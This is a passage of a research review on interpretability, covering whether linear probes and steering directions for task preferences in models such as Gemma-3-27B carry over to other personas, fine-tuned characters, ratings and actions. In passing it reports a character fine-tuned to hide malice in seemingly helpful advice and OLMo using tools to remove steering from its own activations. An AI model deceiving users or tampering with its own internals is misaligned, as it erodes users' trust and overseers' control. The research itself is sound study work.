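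Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the probes' predictions are drawn towards the Assistant's preferences. They checked because some writers describe every persona as a mask worn by a single underlying agent, and if that agent resembled the Assistant, its preferences might show up in every prediction. After they controlled for the training and test personas, the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities most. The Assistant's came second, but too close to Aura's and the strategist's to separate the three.

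The seven probes also point in largely different directions. The average cosine between two of them is 0.09 (an angle of about 85 degrees), and the highest is 0.31, between the strategist and the mathematician. By comparison, removing a whole collection of tasks from the training data never brought the cosine below 0.705.

Probes with a low cosine may still read the same thing. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first makes the same predictions as a probe that uses only the second, even though their directions are at right angles. With 5,376 activations, many of them correlated, many different sets of weights can give similar predictions. Gilg and colleagues therefore put more trust in the transfer scores. Training two Assistant probes on separate halves of the tasks would provide a useful comparison. If their cosine were 0.7, that would suggest the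 personas differ in how they encode preferences, but if it were also low, the 0.09 would be little evidence of a difference.

Transfer also depends on which persona supplies the training data. Swapping the training and test personas typically changes the score by 0.19, and by 0.45 for evil and the mathematician. The contrarian's probe transfers best at every layer tested, although it is the worst at predicting its own persona. The slacker's probe is the best at predicting its own persona but transfers worst.

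One plausible reason is that a slacker's preferences follow from a visible property of the task, how much work it takes. A probe can score high using that property alone, but it then helps little with a persona that doesn't mind work. The probes trained after Gemma's preference vector was removed also scored high in the training condition but transferred poorly.

### An earlier result with the opposite sign

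The same evil character appears in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* as "the sadist", and there the Assistant's probe scored −0.16. That is about what one would expect from a probe that kept predicting the Assistant's preferences. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Earlier write-up | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to train the probe | 10,000 | 4,000 |
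| Layer | 31 | 32 |
| Token | marker that opens the model's turn | marker that closes the user's turn |
| Tasks used to measure the persona's utilities | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Score on the evil character | −0.16 | +0.243 |

None of these looks important enough to reverse a result. Neighbouring layers and tokens give nearly identical scores when the probe predicts the Assistant's own utilities. But two probes can make similar predictions for the Assistant and different ones under an unusual persona. Without an experiment that changes one item at a time, the positive sign for this character looks fragile.

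In the earlier write-up, the Assistant's probe transferred unevenly across personas. It scored 0.74 on a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 on an aesthete who detests mathematics, but only 0.38 on a ruthless villain. A probe trained on the villain scored 0.68 on the sadist. So the sadist's activations contained information that a linear probe trained on another persona could use, even though the Assistant's probe didn't pick it up.

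Training the probe on more personas improves its predictions for new ones, even with the total number of training tasks held at 2,000. The average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four. Variety may lead the probe to rely on activations that track preference for every persona, since features peculiar to one persona no longer fit all the data. But a larger set is also more likely to include a persona similar to the test persona, as the villain is to the sadist. Leaving out whole groups of similar personas would distinguish the two explanations.

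### Characters trained into the weights

A persona prompt leaves the model's weights as they were. Fine-tuning changes them, and the evidence on whether probes survive this is contradictory.

Probes did not carry over between the Assistant and a sadist persona that Gilg and colleagues created by fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples. Half the examples were written in a sadist's voice, and half contained harmful medical or financial advice. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs and kept nearly all of its general ability. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked in its own setting, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, so the activations do contain the preferences.

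A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B transferred to fine-tuned versions of the model. Other researchers had fine-tuned it into eleven characters, with traits such as sarcasm, remorse or a love of poetry, and the probe beat the utility-correlation baseline for all eleven. It also beat the baseline for a twelfth character, trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. That character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These comparisons use the best of five layers for each character, which somewhat favours the probe.

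The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which one is typical. Qwen is about fifteen times as large as Llama-3.1-8B and has a different architecture. Most of the Llama characters are mild, whereas the sadist reverses many of the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might compress the preferences of all its personas into shared activations, while a larger one has room to represent them separately. The seven-persona experiment used only Gemma, so we also don't know how well a probe would have worked on Qwen if the sadist had only been prompted.

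The −0.10 is also hard to interpret because Gilg and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned sadist's utilities correlate with the Assistant's. If that correlation were −0.5, a probe score of −0.10 would be a large shift towards the new preferences, by the same standard that makes +0.243 a success for the evil persona, though it would still be useless for prediction. Fine-tuning Gemma into the same sadist, and reporting this baseline correlation, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the training.

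Gilg and colleagues have changed the wording of their main claim. They wrote in an earlier abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, that the preference representation is "largely shared across personas". In the revised abstract, they write that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The newer wording fits the evidence better, since transfer averaged 0.44 and the result for the fine-tuned sadist was near zero.

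### Preference or obedience?

Most of the persona prompts state what the character likes. The slacker's prompt, for example, calls one-sentence factual questions perfect and multi-step proofs a burden. A probe that measured how well a task fits the instructions would therefore behave much like one that measured preference, and would pass many of the tests above.

Gilg and colleagues give six replies to this objection. Three rely on steering the model along the probe's direction, and three concern the probe's predictions.

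One argument is that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, so training didn't reward it for detecting obedience to one. They acknowledge that this is not a finding. The Assistant's own preferences come from training to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, so a signal for "this is what I am supposed to do" could predict them quite well.

They also point to the conflicting prompts, where no instruction determines the answer. This reply is better, but it has the weakness described earlier because many of the tasks in that test involve no conflict.

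The Llama characters provide the best evidence of the three. Their traits are in the weights, and the model receives no description of them, so compliance with a persona prompt can't explain the transfer. One could still object more broadly that the probe tracks how well a task suits the current character, wherever that character comes from. But this is hard to distinguish from the claim that the probe tracks preferences. If a character consistently chooses the tasks that suit it, then it prefers those tasks by the definition used in this research.

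Tasks that a model keeps rejecting even when the prompt tells it to love them would show whether the probe tracks preference or, more narrowly, compliance with the prompt. A probe for compliance should score these tasks high, and a probe for preference should score them low. Such tasks should be easy to find among harmful requests, where a model's training often overrides the prompt.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, connects these results to a philosophical dispute about role-play. If the Assistant is only one of many characters that a language model has learned to represent, the model's apparent preferences should change with the character, and Williams thinks the findings of Gilg and colleagues support this. He distinguishes between a model that plays a character with fictional preferences and one that creates a character with real preferences, and he tentatively favours the first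 view. The transfer scores can't show which view is right, because the activations should change with the character on either one.

### When a conversation changes the persona

A model can also take on a role without a prompt that assigns one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this in the same model, Gemma-3-27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and trained a linear classifier on the activations at the answer to tell factual answers from false ones.

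In an empty context, the classifier worked well on new questions. Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The classifier now scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed. The researchers suspected that these directions represented which answer was expected of the model rather than which was true, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data to obtain a direction that did not reverse.

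That direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only on the subject under discussion. In one conversation, a model talked about its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Afterwards the classifier got questions on those subjects backwards, while its scores on basic science barely changed. The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, but on general questions it was still 95%.

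Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the content of the conversation. When the model debated both sides of whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side it was arguing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, even when the model had supposedly written them. The results were similar whether Gemma generated the conversation or Lampinen and colleagues supplied a script from elsewhere. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the scores hardly changed in the 4-billion version.

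This is a failure for a factuality probe, because the facts don't change during the conversation, but similar behaviour would be a success for a preference probe if the model's choices had changed too. Interpreting a shift in a probe's score therefore requires a separate measurement of what the probe is supposed to track. Lampinen and colleagues warn against relying on a probe in contexts unlike its training data, and the results on personas are a reason for the same caution about utilities.

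They didn't fit utilities, and Gilg and colleagues put the character's description directly before the task in their persona tests. We therefore don't know how well a preference probe tracks a persona that emerges over many turns. Gemma's answers about chakras drifted, which suggests that its choices between tasks on that subject could drift too, so testing this would require fitting new utilities at several points in the same conversation.

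## Do utilities from paired choices carry over to ratings, self-reports and actions?

So far, every probe has had to predict a choice between two options, even when the topic or the persona changed. People who use probes often care about other behaviour, such as whether a model will say it dislikes a task, refuse it or do it badly. The direct test would be to train a probe on utilities from paired choices, then correlate its scores with the same model's ratings of the same tasks. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. A few experiments on activations come close to this test, and other studies compare a model's choices with its other behaviour without using a probe.

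### Steering ratings with a direction learned from choices

In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg added a probe direction derived from paired choices to Gemma's activations while the model rated 200 tasks one at a time, in three response formats. Steering moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

The effect depended on where he steered. Ratings rose fairly steadily with steering strength in two of the three formats when he steered at the marker that opens the model's turn, the token he had trained the probe on. Steering while the model wrote its answer gave almost the same result, but steering on the words of the task had no noticeable effect. He also found no strong effect on open questions such as "how do you feel?", though the sample was small.

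Steering on the task's own words shifts paired choices, so it is puzzling that it fails to shift ratings. One possible reason is that a model has to attend back to both tasks to compare them, but may base a rating mostly on a summary at the end of the prompt. If so, a direction could influence choices and ratings through different routes, and success in shifting one would be little evidence that it can shift the other.

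Steering is also an easier test than prediction. It pushes the ratings of all tasks the same way, but a probe has to score the tasks that Gemma rates highly above those it rates poorly. Steering with a direction that only represented "about to give a favourable answer" would still shift the ratings, but that direction might not predict which tasks Gemma rates highly. Gilg reports a control with random directions for paired choices but not for ratings.

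The closest example of transfer between types of answer concerns answer quality rather than preference. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fits a linear readout of whether an answer is correct, using activations from yes-or-no questions, then applies it unchanged to prompts that call for "A" or "B", or for a full sentence. As the penalty on large weights is relaxed, accuracy on yes-or-no questions keeps improving after accuracy on the other formats has started to fall, so the best setting for yes-or-no questions is not the best for transfer. Tuning a utility probe on held-out paired choices, as Gilg and colleagues do, could lead to the same problem.

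The position of the readout matters too. A readout fitted before the model has seen any question about correctness ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one with probability 0.741. One fitted where the model is about to respond scores 0.818, but the first readout scores only 0.730 when applied at that later position. The later activations contain more information about correctness, which the earlier direction misses. If utilities behave the same way, a probe trained on a task description could predict ratings poorly even when the model's activations contain the information needed to predict them well.

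### How well do ratings agree with paired comparisons?

The largest comparison is by Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Wellbeing*, a follow-up to *Utility Engineering*. They showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, asked which had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted utilities to the answers. They also asked the model to rate how happy each conversation had made it from 1 to 7. According to the review by Williams, the utilities and ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models.

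That is a modest correlation for two questions about the same conversations. If both measures follow bell curves, they would rank two random conversations in the same order about 66% of the time. Agreement increases with a model's capability, which the average doesn't show.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Suppose, for illustration, that two repeats of the ratings would correlate at 0.6, and two repeats of the utilities at 0.9. Then even if ratings and utilities measured the same thing, they would correlate at only √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.47 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.64.

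Ratings may be unreliable. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on wellbeing and found that adding irrelevant material to the prompt, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word, generally changed the models' answers. Averages over many items may be more robust. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 workplace scenarios, first choosing among three strategies for handling emotions and then rating each strategy from 1 to 5. The links between the characters' personalities and their preferred strategies were largely the same in both formats.

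Ratings and paired choices may also measure different things. In a small hackathon project, Llama-3.1-70B rated how it was doing after every turn of a conversation, then chose which of two whole conversations had been better to go through. One pair contained the same turns in a different order. The version that ended in scolding had the higher total rating, 52.8 against 48.4, but the model's probability of choosing the version that ended in an apology and praise was 1.00. Neither the total nor the last rating consistently predicted its choices. The project covered only one writing task, but it shows how a model could give stable ratings and stable choices that appear to contradict each other.

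Ren and colleagues have another argument that the measures share a common source. They optimised text and images to win forced choices, and found that these "euphorics" also raised the models' self-reports and made their replies more positive. But one of the texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and freshly baked bread, which should raise any measure that responds to pleasant words, whether or not the model has a preference. The images are more interesting because they look like noise to people, though the models describe them as kittens, hearts and smiley faces.

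Williams also objects that the paired question assumes the model can be happy, which might lead it to play a character who is. The rating question makes the same assumption, so some of the 0.47 could come from the model playing that character in both cases.

### What is specific to one model?

Models share many preferences, such as most preferring creative work to abuse, and this alone produces some agreement between any two measures. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) separates this shared ordering from the differences between individual models. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations, in five question formats. In one format, the model made the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*. In two others, the stakes rose step by step until the model stopped accepting an outcome in exchange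 for points. In the fourth, the model stated an exchange rate directly, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice.

Most of the variation between models' profiles (87.6%) depended on the format, and only 12.4% was the same across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Averaged over all five formats, the profiles had a generalisability coefficient (a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect) of 0.348. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The same calculation implies that the model-specific profiles from two single formats would correlate at only about 0.10.

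This doesn't conflict with the 0.47, which includes preferences that all models share. But a probe's advantage over a text encoder should come largely from what is specific to the model, and according to Hung's figures, very little of that carries over to another format.

His result may not hold for ordinary tasks. All 15 outcomes concern the model's own situation, which developers often train models to discuss cautiously. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too many answers that he couldn't score, so the main analysis covers only five. Some formats also measure different things. How much of something a model will tolerate for points is not quite the same as how it ranks that thing against others.

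### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities predict free-text answers. They asked models questions with several possible outcomes and counted how often the reply picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of outcomes, since random picking would succeed 50% of the time with two outcomes and 20% with five. The test also still asks the model to make a choice, although the model can phrase it freely.

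In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 entities that could receive donations. The researchers then measured several other kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

| What the model does | Rank correlation with its paired preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranks 36 entities in one reply | 0.91 to 0.92 |
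| Advises a user which of two should get a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divides $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Gives donation advice with fewer refusals | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answers reading questions correctly when an entity would benefit | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in a third, no clear relation in the other two |

Agreement tends to weaken as the behaviour becomes less like a paired choice. As expected, the correlations are highest when models advise a user which of two entities to support, since this is almost the same question as the original. Refusals are a better test because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But refusals and choices could still have a common cause, as a controversial entity might both lose comparisons and trigger cautious refusals.

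The effects on the reading questions are tiny, even in the two models where the correlations look substantial. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. Each entity appeared with thousands of questions, so even small differences in accuracy could produce a consistent ranking. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on harder tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten entities per model on those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

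### Do models act on their preferences when it costs them something?

Tagliabue and Dung compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did in a simulated building. They asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. The model could then visit four rooms and answer the letters in them. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had letters with coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model.

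When left to explore, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its favourite topics and about two of each of the other kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 read 9.8 on its favourites and between two and three of each of the other kinds. Favourites made up 26% of the letters Claude Sonnet 3.7 read, compared with 25% expected by chance. Stated interests therefore predicted behaviour in two of the three models.

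When the models earned coins for entering rooms, with ten times as many for the critical letters as for the favourites, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 switched to reading more critical letters. Sonnet 4 read 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 favourites, and Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Opus 4 still read slightly more favourites, 3.6 against 3.3. The coins had no stated use, so the models seem to have treated collecting them as a goal in itself. With ten sessions per condition, small differences such as Opus 4's are weak evidence of a preference.

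In another condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical one cost 2. Opus 4 read more favourites than anything else, but this is weak evidence about the strength of its preferences because the price didn't force it to give anything up. Each model started with 200 free coins, and Opus 4's average session would have cost about 194 even if it had paid the entry fee again for every letter.

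Ren and colleagues gave models a simpler way to act, a function that ended the conversation. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with low fitted utilities, which links paired comparisons to an action. Williams points out that this link was much stronger in some models than in others. He also suggests that a model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end the conversation and to report feeling sad about it.

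### Rewards that do not improve the work

If a model ranks an outcome highly, we might expect it to work harder to bring it about. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models entered writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as an intervention to save 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's fitted ranking. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the outcomes.

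Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons to check that the quality of the writing could change at all.

| First version | Second version | Share of decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

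The 95% interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which allows for a small effect but rules out anything close to the effect of asking for more effort. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome. A larger gap in utility didn't help either. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on the same study, the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than offering no outcome.

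A commenter on the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely showed suspicion in their written reasoning. This answers only part of the objection, because training against harmful requests might make a model write worse for a sponsor of bioweapons even if it thinks the sponsor is fictional, whereas a reward should motivate a model only if it believes the reward is real.

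Another commenter asked how people would behave in the same competition. The study has no human comparison, which makes the result harder to interpret. A professional essayist who cares more about pandas than about some other species may still write equally good essays for both.

The harmful outcomes also complicate the claim that utilities don't affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman chose them because the models had probably been trained against them. They didn't place these outcomes on each model's fitted scale, but the outcomes would presumably have come near the bottom. Among the ranked outcomes, the one exception to the null result appeared at the largest gaps in utility. It came entirely from political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked. In the other three domains, both outcomes involved saving lives, so a model would probably favour even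 the low-ranked one. Utility may matter only when an outcome is bad enough to make a model hold back.

A third commenter cited research in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The reply distinguished a model's attitude to a task from its attitude to the task's consequences, since a model that says it likes a task may just expect to do it well. This matters for probes because Gilg and colleagues trained theirs on preferences between tasks, so a null result for rewards is little evidence of whether Gemma does better on the tasks it prefers.

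### A hidden state that does affect later choices

The results in Berg and Kaiser (2026), *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, seem at first to point the other way. They had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model was processing the passages about one zone, they steered its activations along a direction for positive or negative feeling, which they had built from short emotional texts. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

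Models favoured zones with positive steering and avoided those with negative steering. They could have been reacting to the words they had written, so Berg and Kaiser also generated all the text without steering and applied steering only when the model reread the passages. The text was then identical in every condition, so the conditions differed only in the stored results of earlier computation that a model uses as it continues. The effect remained in five of the seven models they tested. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues found their preference vector.

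These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. The final measure is another forced choice, so it shows that an internal state can influence what a model picks, but not that it affects how well the model works. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, which suggests that the models stored what they read as a fact about the zone rather than as a memory of how they had felt.

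In one of their experiments, OLMo-2-32B could act, using tools to add or remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. It regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It removed steering in random directions less often, and it didn't seek out positive steering. As in the writing competition, there was a response to something bad but none to something good. The two studies are too different to establish a pattern, but if there is one, a utility probe might predict a model's actions only at the low end of the scale.

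### What weak agreement implies for a probe

If a probe's errors are unrelated to ratings, its scores will correlate with the ratings at the product of two correlations, the one between its scores and the utilities from paired choices and the one between those utilities and the ratings. Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores and utilities for Gemma, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between utilities and ratings across models. Multiplying these gives 0.41, but this is only an illustration because the two figures come from different experiments.

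But the errors may well be related to the ratings. In general, the correlation can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a probe's predictions correlate with choices at 0.87, and choices correlate with ratings at 0.47, the probe's correlation with ratings can be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.84. A probe that predicts choices well could therefore predict ratings very well or not at all. If choices and ratings correlated at 0.95 instead, the range would narrow to between 0.67 and 0.98, so a probe that did well on choices would also do reasonably well on ratings. A probe trained on paired preferences should therefore predict donation advice well, but we can infer little from its score on choices about how it would do on self-reports.

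The 0.47 correlation between utilities and ratings would also be the baseline for the missing experiment. A probe that correlated more strongly with ratings, at 0.6 for instance, would seem to have picked up something common to both measures and left out some of what is specific to choices. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment can't be used for this test because the utilities themselves barely predict the quality of the writing. A probe could measure those utilities perfectly and still fail to predict quality.

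A single probe could in principle predict both choices and ratings well, even if the two agree only weakly. If they correlate at 0.47, the average of the two, put on the same scale, correlates with each at √((1 + 0.47)/2), or about 0.86. A probe that reads a task before any question follows could predict that average, even though it gives the task the same score whichever question comes next. But training on paired choices alone would fit the probe to the choices, not to the average. Researchers would have to train it on both kinds of answer, much as Gilg improved transfer to new personas by training on several at once.

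## Does the model use the direction that the probe finds?

A utility probe could find a number in Gemma's activations that usually rises with its preferences but doesn't affect its choices. A new question format could then change the number without changing the choices, or the reverse. A barometer has the same weakness. Its needle predicts rain, but turning it by hand doesn't make it rain, and the prediction fails if someone carries the barometer up a mountain, because the air pressure drops there whatever the weather.

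Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, built a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations that distinguishes settled gains and losses from open ones, such as a fall in shares that the owner hasn't sold. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs of prompts. But the direction gave no reliable control over how much the model bet. When they added it to the activations while the model chose a bet, the median change was zero at every strength, and subtracting it didn't produce the opposite effect.

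### Steering the choice between two tasks

While Gemma-3-27B read a prompt with two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction of a layer-23 probe to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it from those at the other's. At the highest strength they report, the added vector was 6% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. Over 150 pairs, Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at one extreme of steering strength and 99% at the other. A random direction had no effect.

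The 1% and the 99% are one result, because raising a poem and lowering a proof is the same intervention whichever task counts as the steered one. The two figures should therefore add up to 100%.

Gilg and colleagues picked the layer using 50 pairs that partly overlap with the 150, and they chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. Neither choice could plausibly produce an effect this large. In their comparison with Qwen, Gemma's swing (the difference in choice probability between steering up and steering down) is already 0.94 at a strength of 5%.

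*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had reported a much weaker effect and called its own causal evidence weak.

| | Earlier write-up | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 | 23 |
| Strength, as a share of activation length | 3% | up to 6% |
| Pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced between harmless and harmful tasks |
| Effect on choices | about 17 percentage points | from about 1% to 99% |
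| Random direction | −0.8 points on average | no effect |

The layer is probably the main reason for the difference. In the later paper, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 and had little effect above layer 35. More strength probably wouldn't have helped at layer 31, since the effect there already peaked at 3%. The earlier experiment used borderline pairs, which should have helped because close choices are easier to change. However, it pooled both orders when selecting them, so a pair on which Gemma always took the first task also counted as borderline, and those choices may be hard to change.

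Steering works best at earlier layers than prediction does. Most of the transfer results use the probe from layer 32, and the probes' directions only become stable from about layer 26. The vector that controls choices therefore differs slightly from the one that predicted them on new topics and personas, although the layer-23 probe also predicts utilities well, with a correlation of 0.874.

Steering only one of the two tasks gave a swing of about 0.5. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of the swing came from making a task less likely to be chosen. Adding the direction to a harmless task raised its chance of being chosen to only about 50%.

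The direction might represent how prominent a task is in the model's processing rather than how much the model favours it, a possibility Gilg and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out. Asking Gemma which of the two tasks it would rather skip could test this. Adding the direction to the poem should make Gemma choose to skip the proof if the direction represents preference, but skip the poem if it represents prominence. This would also test whether steering works under a different wording.

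### Steering other characters

The Assistant's direction also steers Gemma when it plays other characters. Across the persona prompts, the share of choices that went to the steered task ranged from about 5% to 95%. For the evil character, the range was 5.9% to 94.1%. Gilg and colleagues then moved the evil character's description to an earlier message, had the model reply "Understood.", and asked for the choice in a new message. The range narrowed slightly, to between 9.9% and 90.1%.

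Steering along the direction controls the evil character's choices almost completely, even though the Assistant's probe predicted that character's utilities with a correlation of only 0.243. Steering is an easier test than prediction, as it was for ratings, so near-perfect steering under a new persona is weak evidence that a probe's predictions will transfer to that persona.

Gilg and colleagues use these experiments to argue that the direction doesn't just represent compliance with the persona prompt. When they steer towards a harmless task, the evil character picks it, even though this contradicts the character's description. They reason that a compliance signal would have pushed the character towards the harmful task whichever task they steered towards. This rules out a general signal to obey the prompt, but the direction could still represent how well a particular task fits the prompt.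 Steering towards a harmless task would then make that task seem to fit, and the character would choose it.

Moving the description to an earlier message doesn't resolve this, because the model can still refer back to it. The Assistant is better evidence because it has no persona prompt to comply with, and the direction moves its choices just as strongly.

### Better prediction and no steering on Qwen

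Steering has much less effect on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma. At layer 38, the probe's correlation with utilities is 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer, but steering Qwen at that layer gives a swing of 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering at five other layers gave swings between −0.05 and 0.03. At layer 38, strengths up to twice the length of the activations never produced a swing above 0.17, and the swing didn't grow steadily with strength.

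The Qwen pilot used ten pairs, which is too few to measure a small effect but enough to notice one as large as Gemma's. The choice of layers is a bigger problem. Gemma's window, layers 17 to 26 of 62, spans about 27% to 42% of the network's depth. The layers tested on Qwen lie at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%. If Qwen's window is at a similar depth, the pilot did not test it. Testing layers 13 to 20 of Qwen's 48 would check this and take little compute.

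Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that steering along a single direction has weaker effects on such models. The effect of steering one layer can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering with a probe's weights at one layer disappeared a few layers later, while the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the end.

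Lu and colleagues steered an older Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, at a single layer along their Valence-Assent Axis. This shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Their axis follows the main variation in the activations, unlike a probe's weights, and this difference may affect how the model responds to steering.

Suppose one activation equals a task's utility plus the length of its description, and a second activation equals the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the utility rises by 1 while the length stays the same, the activations change by (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second activation, as if the description had become shorter.

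*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. The directions ranged from one that corrects for unrelated variation to the simple difference between the average activations of two classes. At equal side effects on unrelated text, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction for reading was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. An obvious next step on Qwen-3.5-122B would be to steer with its average activations on tasks it likes minus those on tasks it dislikes.

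That might fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that such a difference perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones in Gemma 2-2B, but adding it made the model fabricate more answers instead of declining to answer. A second direction, nearly at right angles to the first, detected invented things about equally well.

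A direction's effect can also depend on the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four models and found that only a few dozen of the thousands of possible directions have much effect on the output in a given context. Those directions differ between contexts, and the same direction can promote a concept in one prompt and suppress it in another. Gemma's response to steering in one choice format is therefore limited evidence about what the direction would do in another.

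### Deleting the direction

If Gemma's choices depended on the direction, removing it should change them. Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token's activations, then compared the model's most common choice over three attempts with its usual one. The choice stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering works best.

A direction can be sufficient to change a choice without being necessary for it. Suppose Gemma's choice depends on the sum of ten numbers, and a poem scores 1 higher than a proof on each. Deleting one number cuts the poem's total lead from 10 to 9, so Gemma still chooses the poem. Adding 12 to the proof's score on that number instead makes Gemma choose the proof. Such redundancy fits the earlier finding that probes still predict preferences on familiar topics after the first direction is removed.

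Deleting random directions disrupted the choices more than deleting the probe's direction did. Agreement with the usual choice fell to between 75% and 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction overlaps with several directions that the model does use. The random deletions may also have removed more of the activations. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1.4% of a vector's length. A good probe avoids directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, so its direction may account for less. The control matched the length of the directions but not the amount each deletion removed, and reporting those amounts would help explain the result.

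Later layers might also restore what an earlier deletion removed, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction at all 80 layers of a model. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the test and from 23 to 5 in the other, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), the effect of deletion depended on the layer. Adding one direction to Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18 switched its output from English to Chinese. Deleting that direction in the early and middle layers left its Chinese output almost unchanged, but deleting it at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.89 to 0.18. Gilg and colleagues' result at layers 23, 25 and 32 therefore doesn't show that Gemma could do without the direction altogether.

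A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations used by a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features. Deleting features that affected both the probe's score and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting the same number of features that mainly affected the probe's score flipped about 6%, even though it changed that score more.

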